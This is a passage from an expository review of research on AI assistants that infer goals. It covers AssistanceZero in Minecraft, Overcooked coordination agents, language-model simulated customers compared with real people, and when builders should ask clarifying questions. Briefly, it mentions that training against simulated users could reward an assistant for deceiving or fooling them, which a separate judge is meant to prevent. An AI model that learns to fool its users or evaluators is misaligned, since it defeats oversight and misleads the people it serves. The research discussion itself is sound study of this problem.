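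$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.10.$$

Removing each of the other 19 stones now has an expected reward of about $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. AssistanceZero does not use this formula, but its network can learn the same pattern from simulated games in which people break blocks they don't want.

The correction takes the person one action instead of 20, which makes wrong guesses much easier to fix. It doesn't save effort compared with building alone, because without the assistant there would have been no fourth course to remove.

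This depends on the person being able to undo things. In the stacking task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the person can only add blocks, and a robot that starts with the wrong belief may finish the wrong shape whatever the person does. In Minecraft, the person can also break a block, which is strong evidence against every house that contains it.

Nobody programmed the assistant to respond to corrections like this, and Laidlaw and colleagues call the behaviour emergent. In their two other examples, the assistant digs out the inside of a foundation after the person digs the outline, and continues a roof the person has started, leaving the person free to work elsewhere. These are selected clips, and the researchers did not count how often the assistant behaved this way or misread a correction.

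The SFT assistant probably had little chance to learn such repairs. An expert helper seldom builds a whole layer too high, so nine sessions would contain few examples of fixing that mistake. An imitator that makes a mistake its teacher never made has no correction to copy. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that a similar build-up of small errors explains why their purely imitative simulated builders finished less of each house than real people did.

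### Was it a fair contest?

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two assistants had unequal training. AssistanceZero practised for the equivalent of nearly 5,500 full-length games, all scored against the true blueprint, while the SFT assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. A company training an assistant for real users would not normally have a perfect record of what each user wanted, so AssistanceZero's advantage may be hard to reproduce outside a game.

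Access to the true reward was not enough by itself, since PPO also had it and its best version built only 7% of the house. A large amount of data was not enough either. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 sessions and built 2%, but those sessions showed a builder rather than a helper. No assistant in the comparison learned by imitating a large number of examples of good help.

Two results suggest that such an assistant could do well. First, the human expert was rated 4.0, and a perfect copy of the expert would presumably get the same rating, well above AssistanceZero's 3.1. Second, AssistanceZero relies partly on imitation, since its policy head learns to copy the search's choices and helps just as much without the search. A network of this kind can therefore learn to help by copying if it has enough good examples, although AssistanceZero's network was also learning to predict the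 blueprint. Imitation failed with nine sessions, but the experiment did not test it with several thousand.

Laidlaw and colleagues defend the design as similar to how developers train language models, with a large amount of general data followed by a small amount of expert data. They also tried hard to get the most out of the nine sessions. But the 540-way search used a slower simulated builder than the main test did. Working alone for 20 minutes, the slower builder finishes 71% of a house, compared with 91% for the one in the test, and the best settings for one may not be the best for the other. AssistanceZero, in contrast, had trained with the same builder used in the test.

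That familiarity may have made AssistanceZero's lead in simulation larger. The researchers respond that the assistant also helped real people, whom it had never met, and worked with most of the other simulated builders they tried. The study with people is the stronger evidence, because participants preferred AssistanceZero by a wide margin. It supports the ranking of the assistants more than the exact figure of 26%.

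The absence of RLHF is harder to justify. In a conference summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues say that the rival used techniques similar to those behind ChatGPT, but it had only the first stages of that training, without the human feedback. Besides the difficulty of rating single actions, the paper gives two reasons for stopping there. RLHF usually trains a single agent, while this game has two, and SFT alone can bring a language model close to the performance of one trained with full RLHF.

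RLHF would have needed adapting to handle the second agent and the difficulty of rating single actions, but this may have been possible. For instance, raters could have compared minute-long clips, which would have shown what the helper's movements led to. The success of SFT in language models is only weak evidence that human feedback would have added little here. Fine-tuning on a few examples can work well for a large language model that already has most of the necessary abilities, but the SFT assistant in this game could barely help, so human feedback had plenty of room to improve it.

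The comparison also didn't include an assistant that follows commands, because the game has no chat. A single sentence such as "stone walls, four blocks high, all the way round" could specify 80 blocks, so an assistant that obeyed it might have saved people more work than one that had to infer the same plan from their first few stones, though typing commands might have tired them. The human expert also had to work without chat, so even the rating of 4.0 doesn't show how useful a helper could be if the builder could talk to it. The study measures what an assistant can achieve by watching, and provides little evidence about whether it should watch instead of taking orders.

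Participants also knew exactly what they wanted. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises assistance games for assuming that every person has a true utility function, a single scale on which they value outcomes. The assistant may be uncertain which function a person has, but the model doesn't allow for a person who has none, such as someone whose values cannot be weighed against each other. The blueprint removed this difficulty in the Minecraft game, since the 16 participants only had to copy a house. The houses' original designers could build whatever they liked, and some may have changed their minds as they went. An assistant that quickly settles on one house could be a nuisance to someone still deciding.

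An assistant can outperform an SFT assistant without explicitly inferring goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much influence a person has over what happens next. The method learns from existing text and does not estimate a reward for the user's goal. On difficult coding problems, it raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline. Coding and house building are too different to compare the two gains, but this result suggests that beating a weak SFT assistant is not a demanding test.

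### From Minecraft to chatbots

The company Gensyn has released a public version of the set-up, called BlockAssist. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and retrains on a recording of each session its user completes, so it could in principle learn one person's habits over many houses. In the original study, the assistant's network stayed fixed while people played, and it adapted only to what had happened in the current game. Gensyn presents BlockAssist as an early demonstration and gives no figures comparing it with another assistant or with people building alone, so it does not test the original result.

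Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same approach for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would then judge whether the task was done. The researchers expect this to reward clarifying questions and reduce the incentive to deceive, because the judge would have access to the task and the assistant would gain nothing by merely convincing the user.

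Later work casts doubt on the simplest kind of simulated user, a chatbot told to act like a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which such chatbots were more predictable and cooperative than real users, and wrote more tidily. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained on what real users wrote simulated users better, and that assistants performed worse with these more realistic simulated users. Laidlaw and colleagues had allowed for this by suggesting further training on real chats.

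The separate judge may not be the best source of reward either. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants learned more, and with less computation, when the simulated user scored each reply than when an outside model did. The experiment measured how well the assistants' answers met a checklist, but it did not test whether an assistant would learn to fool the simulated user, which the separate judge is meant to prevent.

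## Simulated partners compared with real people

The doubts about simulated users apply to games as well as chats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS with a program that planned much as CLIPS expects people to, and AssistanceZero built 26% of the house for a simulated builder it had trained with. To find out how far such results apply to real people, researchers have to test the same assistants with both simulated and real partners. The longest series of these experiments uses a cooking game.

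### A kitchen where the goal is known

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and they have 400 steps to serve as many as they can. Both know this reward from the start, so the game tests whether an agent can adapt to its partner's play and doesn't require it to infer a hidden goal.

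Programs had already become expert at competitive games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves. That works in a contest because an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a shared task a partner's mistake can hurt. For example, an agent might choose a branch of a game that gives both players 8 if its partner replies well, but only 1, the worst result available, if the partner replies badly.

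Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with a copy of itself (self-play), one within a small population of agents, and one with a human model, which was a behaviour clone of recorded players. For each kitchen layout, they had 12 to 17 usable recordings of people playing in pairs. They made two clones from separate halves of these recordings, one for training the agent and one for testing it.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Two clones compared with two people |
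|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily collide | Mostly similar |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different job | Mostly similar |
| Coordination Ring | The players block each other on a narrow loop | Mostly similar |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | Worse |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round | Worse |

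The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match an agent that imitated people when each was paired with the test clone. The agent trained with a human model did better than all of these, although it had never played with that clone before.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The order was the same as in simulation, but the differences were smaller.

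Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when its partner was in the way. People learned to step aside, which a clone cannot do. The clones were also poor models of people in the last two layouts, so training with them helped less there.

The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, after the sessions with people, the researchers improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulated results but did not repeat the sessions, so part of the gap may come from comparing different agents. Second, they removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Real users may well test an assistant's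 limits in this way, and a clone of cooperative players will not reproduce that behavior.

Training an agent with a clone can also make the clone's errors worse. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) explains that reinforcement learning rewards the agent for exploiting the clone's flaws, which leads the pair into situations that the recordings never covered. In the 2019 study, an agent that planned its moves using one clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game when it played with the other clone.

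Yang and colleagues started the clone from a network that already played nearly perfectly, so it only had to learn from the recordings how people fall short. They tested agents in kitchens that varied from game to game, with partners that were also simulated. Agents trained with the improved clones did best, followed by self-play agents and then agents trained with ordinary clones.

### Eight simulated builders

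For the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones of five people: one was trained on nine sessions in which the people built alone, one on nine in which they had an expert helper, and one on all 18. The last three used piKL, which starts from one of the clones and runs a tree search to find moves that are both human-like and useful.

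The table gives each model's prediction error and the percentage of a house it finished alone after 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The error is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the move a person made.

| Builder | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
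| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13 | 30 | 58 |
| Clone, helped sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18 | 40 | 71 |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, helped sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

With natural logarithms, a model that gave every actual move a probability of about 15% would have an error of 1.89, and one that gave every actual move a probability of about one in 200,000 would have an error of 12.23. The reward-maximising models are therefore almost useless for predicting what a person will do next, and they build more than twice as much as people in the first five minutes. The clones predict people best but build too slowly, probably because their small errors add up. The piKL builders predict slightly less well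 than the clones and build at about the pace of real people.

That match comes partly from tuning. A constant in the search controls how closely piKL follows the clone. At a setting of 10, the builder finishes 60% of a house in five minutes, with a prediction error of 2.28. At 50, it finishes 36%, with an error of 1.91. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which gives 44% and 1.98, because it predicted people fairly well and came close to their pace. A simulated builder can also match people's overall pace but pause or change plans at different moments than a person would.

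They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight builders and tested every assistant with all eight, playing 100 games per pairing. In most pairings, the builder took fewer actions than it did alone, and the pair finished at least as much of the house. Assistants trained with piKL builders generally did best, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. One likely reason is that a near-perfect builder rarely makes or corrects a mistake, so its assistant gets little practice at interpreting corrections.

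This test is only partly independent, because six of the eight builders came from the same 18 sessions. An assistant could do well with all six by suiting the habits of the five people recorded in those sessions. The study with 16 participants is stronger evidence, but it included only the assistant trained with the piKL builder based on all the sessions. Nobody has tested whether the other seven assistants would rank the same with real people.

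### The players that clones leave out

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, examined how much of human play the Overcooked clones reproduce. For each recorded game, they calculated what share of the onions a player put in the pots and what share of the soups that player delivered. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range covered by people's games. A test with clones can therefore miss how an assistant behaves with, for example, someone who likes to leave all the deliveries to their partner.

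The new assistant practised with some simulated partners that played only for points and others that had preferences unrelated to the score, such as a liking for a particular ingredient. It was compared with three assistants whose practice partners all played for points in varied ways. In two kitchens, the results with the clones differed from the results with real people. On Counter Circuit, the new assistant averaged 107 points with the clones and the best rival, MEP, averaged 110, but with people the new assistant did significantly better than every rival. On Asymmetric Advantages, the new assistant led MEP by 259 to 248 with the clones, but people scored about the same with all four assistants.

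In another kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup earned the same reward, but the tomatoes were further away. Every assistant that had practised only with point-seeking partners learned to make onion soup. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new assistant scored 278 and the other assistants scored at most 23. This test comes closer to inferring a hidden goal, because the assistant has to work out from its partner's moves which soup the partner prefers.

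The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The new assistant put a wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other assistants, and it was the only one that correctly added another tomato. But with people who chose onions, all four assistants scored between 325 and 344. The scripted partner exaggerates the benefit because it never switches from tomatoes, whereas people who want a high score can switch to onions when the assistant keeps fetching them.

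An assistant may not need recordings of people to learn to work with people. Carroll and colleagues considered whether the clone helped only by exposing their agent to more varied situations, but they thought this unlikely. Later researchers found that an agent trained only with copies of itself could work well with people if it practised in many kitchens.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained six partner agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each, so the partners varied in skill. They then trained an assistant with these partners and had it predict the next state of the kitchen, a task it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's move.

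This assistant scored highest with clones across the five original kitchens, although it had not been trained in any of them. It also scored highest with people in two of those kitchens. Each of the 73 participants played in one kitchen with six different agents. They rated this assistant the most adaptable and found it less frustrating than the others.

The result does not mean that more varied partners are always better. By one measure of how differently a group of partners behaves, a competing method called CoMeDi used more varied partners than Zhang and colleagues did (0.43 compared with 0.30). People still scored lower with the CoMeDi agent, which had practised in only one kitchen. Without the prediction task, the new assistant also did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

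### Language models as customers

In experiments with conversation, the simulated person is now usually a language model. In τ-bench, a common test, an AI agent handles customer-service requests by looking up and changing records under a company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, who has a task such as returning an order.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer. It succeeded less often with four models built to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following their role instructions.

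In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Both teams found that simulated customers were more polite than people and talked differently. The first four rows of the table compare human customers with customers simulated by GPT-4o.

| Share of turns | Simulated customer | People | Study |
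|---|---|---|---|
| Customer is polite | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer's message is short | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer changes approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer asks a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Agent asks a question | 51.8% | 56.3% | Seshadri and colleagues |

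Simulated customers also tend to supply their details before the agent asks. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only the name Sarah, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date. This leaves the agent less to find out, which may be why it asked slightly fewer questions in simulation. Real customers also complain more bluntly, while simulated ones often politely try something else when they run into trouble.

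These habits could distort a comparison between a goal-inferring assistant and a command follower. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time when the user gives every detail. When a detail is missing, the command follower succeeds 40% of the time, and the goal-inferring assistant, which asks about it, 80%. If simulated users leave something out in 10% of conversations, the command follower succeeds 85% of the time overall and the goal-inferring assistant 89%. If real users do so in 50%, the rates are 65% and 85%, so the goal-inferring assistant leads by 20 points with real users but only 4 in the simulation. If users' annoyance at its questions took 5 points off both leads, the command follower would wrongly come out ahead in the simulation.

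Simulated customers appear to make some tasks easier for an agent and others harder. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because an agent with a 25% chance of success on a task will still fail five times in a row 24% of the time. The drop on the tasks with three successes is harder to explain by chance.

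An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the assistant. More capable models are not necessarily more realistic customers. Zhou and colleagues devised an index of similarity to people, on which the best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

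A simulator that reproduced the average customer perfectly would still hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

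Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer had more often misunderstood or left out part of the task. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when real customers needed the agent to check that they had mentioned everything.

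Language models are also poor substitutes for people when rating a conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's range, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. The benchmark's automatic score, which is based on comparing the final records with an expected result, is no better as a measure of satisfaction. People rated 70.6% of failing conversations as successful and about a third of passing ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

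Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on all the differences they had found and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

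Comparing simulated users with real people on "the same task" involves some judgment. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) notes that the instructions in a later version of the benchmark suit a program, since they can prescribe a personality, list every detail at once and reveal the intended solution. The researchers rewrote the tasks for human participants, keeping the objectives but letting people react in their own way. People acting out a written task don't have their own money at stake, as real customers do, so studies of this kind may understate how much simulated users differ from real ones.

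### Which questions need people

The most favourable evidence for simulation comes from Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*. They repeated ten published studies of assistants, on subjects such as when an assistant should interrupt, with language models as the participants, and reproduced the main conclusions. Full records of many of the original studies had not been released, so the comparison relied partly on published descriptions. The models' training data may also have included the original findings, in which case reproducing them would be easier than predicting new results. Xuan and colleagues recommend the method for early design work, before researchers involve people.

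Simulation suits that stage because researchers can replay the same situation thousands of times, change one part of an assistant and measure the effect, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they turned off AssistanceZero's search. Such a test can show that a method works with a partner of known behaviour and help explain why. If an assistant does well with several differently built simulators, its success is less likely to depend on the quirks of one of them.

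Rejecting an assistant on simulated evidence alone is riskier, because people may learn to work around its habits, as they did with the self-play cooks. Choosing between assistants with similar scores is riskier still, as the results from Counter Circuit show. Researchers have barely studied whether customers simulated by language models rank competing assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each gave people only one agent, so neither study can answer this question.

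Zhou and colleagues propose comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. Researchers would report whether the assistants ranked the same with people as in simulation. This would take far fewer participants than repeating every task with people, since testing a single agent took 451.

Experiments with people are needed to measure the size of a benefit and most of what matters about user effort. A program can count a simulated builder's actions, but the simulated builder does not get tired, lose its train of thought or resent an interruption.

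## Asking or acting in Minecraft building dialogues

In the game that AssistanceZero learned to play, the two players could not talk, so the assistant had to work out the blueprint from the person's moves. Other researchers use a Minecraft game with a chat window. An architect who can see the target structure gives instructions to a builder, who cannot see it but is the only one who can move the blocks. After each instruction, the builder can start building or ask a question first. The game ends when the blocks match the target, though according to *BAP v2* (2025) the whole structure can be in a different spot or face another way.

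The main record of people playing this game is the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which contains 509 games and dates from 2019. *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (Shi, Feng and Lipani, 2022) reports that the 150 target structures contain 23.5 blocks on average, but that builders averaged 49.5 block placements and removals per game. Building an average target while misplacing and then removing about 13 blocks would take that many moves, so people seem to have relied heavily on trial and correction.

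### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the builder's best guess is right, $C$ the cost of building the wrong thing, and $c$ the cost of a question. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, the builder should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > c.$$

Suppose placing or removing a block takes two seconds and writing a message takes ten. A question and its answer then take 20 seconds. A wrong guess adds ten seconds for the architect's correction, plus four seconds for each block the builder placed by mistake and has to remove.

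| Blocks at stake | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the guess is less likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 s | Never ask |
| 5 | 30 s | 33% |
| 20 | 90 s | 78% |

If only one block is at stake, the builder should place it without asking, because even a block that was sure to be wrong would be less trouble than a question. A builder who is 70% sure should ask when 20 blocks are at stake. These figures are for a case where the architect is watching and mistakes are easy to undo. If the builder were gluing the blocks together, $C$ would be much higher and more questions would be worth asking.

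### Learning from when people asked

Shi, Feng and Lipani sorted the 4,904 messages that builders wrote in the corpus into eight types.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Showing understanding | 26.4% | "Knew what you meant" |
| Checking work already done | 20.8% | "Is this the cross you wanted?" |
| Question about an instruction | 18.6% | "What color?" |
| Greeting | 16.5% | "Hello!" |
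| Other | 9.2% | "Oh, wwo, sorry!" |
| Question about the whole task | 5.1% | "What are we building?" |
| Status update | 2.1% | "I don't have enough green to continue." |
| Suggestion | 1.2% | "we can just go step by step" |

They then trained a small neural network to predict from the chat and the grid whether the builder would build, ask for clarification or write something else. Only questions about an instruction or the whole task counted as asking for clarification, so "Is this the cross you wanted?" fell into the last category.

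The network was right at 80% of the 2,145 test moments. A program that always predicted building would have been right almost as often, because people built at 75% of those moments. The network recognised 64% of the moments when people asked, and would have built at another 22%. It also asked too often. By the published figures, it chose to ask roughly 309 times, and the person had asked for clarification in only a third of those cases. In some of the others, the person was probably checking finished work.

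The IGLU competitions (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022, took up the same problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021) distinguishes a "silent" builder, which can only follow instructions, from an "interactive" one, which can also ask questions. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected a larger dataset. One person built freely for a minute, then wrote an instruction for rebuilding the result. Another person either followed the instruction or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. For example, the instruction "Built yellow blocks across the north" led to the question "How many yellow blocks should be built?"

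People marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. The label depended partly on who was reading. When three people judged 100 of the instructions again, their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale.

Competitors had to predict which instructions people had marked as unclear. The organisers scored them with $F_1$, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's "unclear" labels that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the unclear instructions that it finds:

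$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They calculated $F_1$ for "clear" in the same way and averaged the two. The test set has 1,293 instructions, 164 of them unclear. A program that never asks would be right 87% of the time, but it would score 0.93 for "clear" and 0 for "unclear", an average of 0.47.

*Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.73 for a language model that saw only the instruction, and 0.76 for two programs that also had information about the blocks already on the grid. The competition entries listed in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) scored between 0.751 and 0.766. A program could reach 0.76 by flagging 150 instructions as unclear, 90 of them correctly. It would miss 74 of the 164 unclear instructions, and 40% of its questions would be about instructions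 the reader had found clear. Because people disagreed so much about the labels, even an excellent program might not have scored much higher.

Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, describe the competition score as a weighted average, which would give "clear" far more influence. This description seems unlikely to be correct, because a program that never asked would then score about 0.81 on the test portion and beat every listed entry.

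These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2022 network was trained on a few thousand examples, and the competition programs used small language models such as BERT, from 2018. Much larger models can now detect a missing colour or number without special training. In a 2026 experiment by Bila and colleagues, three such models generated 168 questions, and 164 of them were about a colour or number that the speaker had left out.

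### "Like that?"

A program trained on people's questions learns when people ask, but people usually ask for reasons other than unclear wording. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 games from the Minecraft corpus in which experts had marked phrases with more than one possible meaning. People usually picked a meaning and carried on, and such a phrase appeared close to the subject of a later question in only one case.

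Builders asked questions when they were uncertain about the task itself. Told to place two orange blocks to the right of another block, one builder asked "how should they be oriented". Others tried to anticipate the instructions with questions such as "Are we repeating the structure?" Builders also placed the blocks first, then wrote "like that?" and waited for a correction. The 100 games contain 218 questions that ask for confirmation and 182 that ask for clarification.

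Showing makes sense when only a few blocks are involved, since the architect can see the result and can often approve it with a word. It can go wrong on bigger jobs. In one game, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder guessed wrong about what this meant and had to redo a lot of work.

Madge and colleagues gave the same conversation to language models, stopping where people had asked something or where the wording was ambiguous. In this case, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across the middle of the grid. The models generally asked about ambiguous wording more often than people did, and about uncertainty over the task less often. None of them asked "like that?" Of 16 ambiguous phrases about objects or places, Llama 3.3 asked directly about five. The human builders asked directly about none, as did the older Llama 2 when it wasn't prompted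 to reason step by step.

The comparison is uneven because the prompt, unlike the human builders' instructions, told the models that they "MUST" include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and the required answer format had a space for one. The models also gave only one reply at each point and never saw the architect's response, so they had little reason to show their work and wait. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the models noticed when told to look for ambiguity than of how often they would ask without that instruction. The models are also several generations old.

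### Whether asking improves the structure

A program that asks exactly when people did may not be a good builder. The person who misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" didn't ask, so a program that asked at that point would lose marks for a question that could have saved a lot of work. Madge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the models' questions would have been useful.

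Madureira and Schlangen call programs of this kind overhearers, because they predict questions in other people's conversations without taking part. They tested whether training the program to act as well would improve its predictions, using a game in which one player describes a picture and the other recreates it from clip art. Learning to place the clip art did little to improve predictions of when people would ask a question. Predicting which object they would ask about was easier.

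To find out whether asking helps, researchers have to let the builder use the answer and then score what it builds. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (2023) took a step in this direction with a builder that detects its own confusion, asks a question, and uses the answer to revise its prediction. Bila and colleagues went further with the benchmark Build What I Mean. The builder gains 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can ask one question per instruction, which loses it 5 points. If its chance of being correct is $p$, building without asking earns $20p - 10$ points on average. A wrong structure scores 20 points less than a correct one, so by the rule above the builder should ask when it is less than 75% sure.

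The instructions come from the same reliable and careless speakers as in the test without questions. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. A builder that has learned the difference between the speakers should fill in the reliable speaker's gaps without asking, but should always ask the careless one. The points in the table are derived from the published averages, and the last three rows are calculated for a hypothetical builder that makes no other mistakes.

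| Builder | Questions to reliable speaker | Questions to careless speaker | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Flawless, never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Flawless, asks about every missing detail | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Flawless, asks only the careless speaker | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

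The two models that often asked questions built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1, which hardly asked any. But Gemini finished with fewer points than GPT-5.1 because it lost almost 60 points by questioning a speaker it could have trusted. People were more selective. In an earlier version of the task, the 40 participants who typed at least one question asked the careless speaker something on 37% of trials and the reliable one on 28%, although nobody answered them.

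The three models may also differ in how well they build, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from asking questions. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, ran a cleaner test on the same benchmark by turning off questions in a single builder. GPT-4o-mini places the blocks on the ground plan, and an ordinary program computes their height. The system built 94.6% of structures correctly with questions and 76.7% without.

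The penalty for asking questions cancelled most of that gain. The full version scored 947 points over 160 instructions, which under the scoring rule implies about 96 questions, or one for every instruction with a missing detail. Its accuracy without questions would have earned about 854 points. Asking raised the score by only about 93 points, and the gain would have disappeared if the penalty had been 6 points per question instead of 5. The finding that questions make structures more accurate is solid, but whether they are worth asking depends on the penalty, which the benchmark's designers chose.

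The value of asking also depends on getting a correct answer. A language model plays the architect and sees the target structure but not the original instruction. When the builder asked how many blocks "the stack" should have, the architect couldn't tell which stack it meant, and 23% of such questions led to errors. If $p_a$ is the probability of building correctly after asking, the builder earns an average of $20p_a - 15$ points by asking, or 0.4 points at 77%. Its guesses about a missing number were right about 65% of the time, which earns an average of 3 points, so asking a vague question was worse than guessing. Whitten and colleagues had the builder name the colour of the stack, which let the architect find the right one. Even so, wrong answers about colour caused 57 of the full system's 104 failures across 12 runs.

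The benchmark makes asking before building look more valuable than it would be in the original game. The builder must submit a finished structure, so it cannot place one block, write "like that?" and correct it. An incorrect structure scores 20 points less than a correct one, whether the mistake involves one block or ten. A person might also find the fifth question in a row more annoying than the first, but the benchmark penalizes every question equally.

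A test with people would need to compare the same builder with and without questions, and measure people's time and corrections as well as the result. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Talking-to-Build*, had 30 people play Minecraft with a builder based on GPT-4 Turbo and with typed commands that required exact coordinates. Players rated the experience higher with the language model (3.36 compared with 3.00 on a scale from 0 to 4), but the study did not isolate the effect of questions. Some newer benchmarks don't allow questions. The prompt in *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models as construction engineers, forbids the builder to ask about dimensions or location and tells it to start building immediately, so it has to guess even when it would be right to ask.

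## Language-model agents that infer a partner's goal

In the building dialogues, the architect tells the builder what to do, but a helper in someone's home may get no instructions and have to work out from the person's movements whether they are laying the table or loading the dishwasher. Researchers test this in simulated homes. The first helpers used planning programs and small neural networks, and later ones use language models to infer the goal.

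### Watching first, helping later

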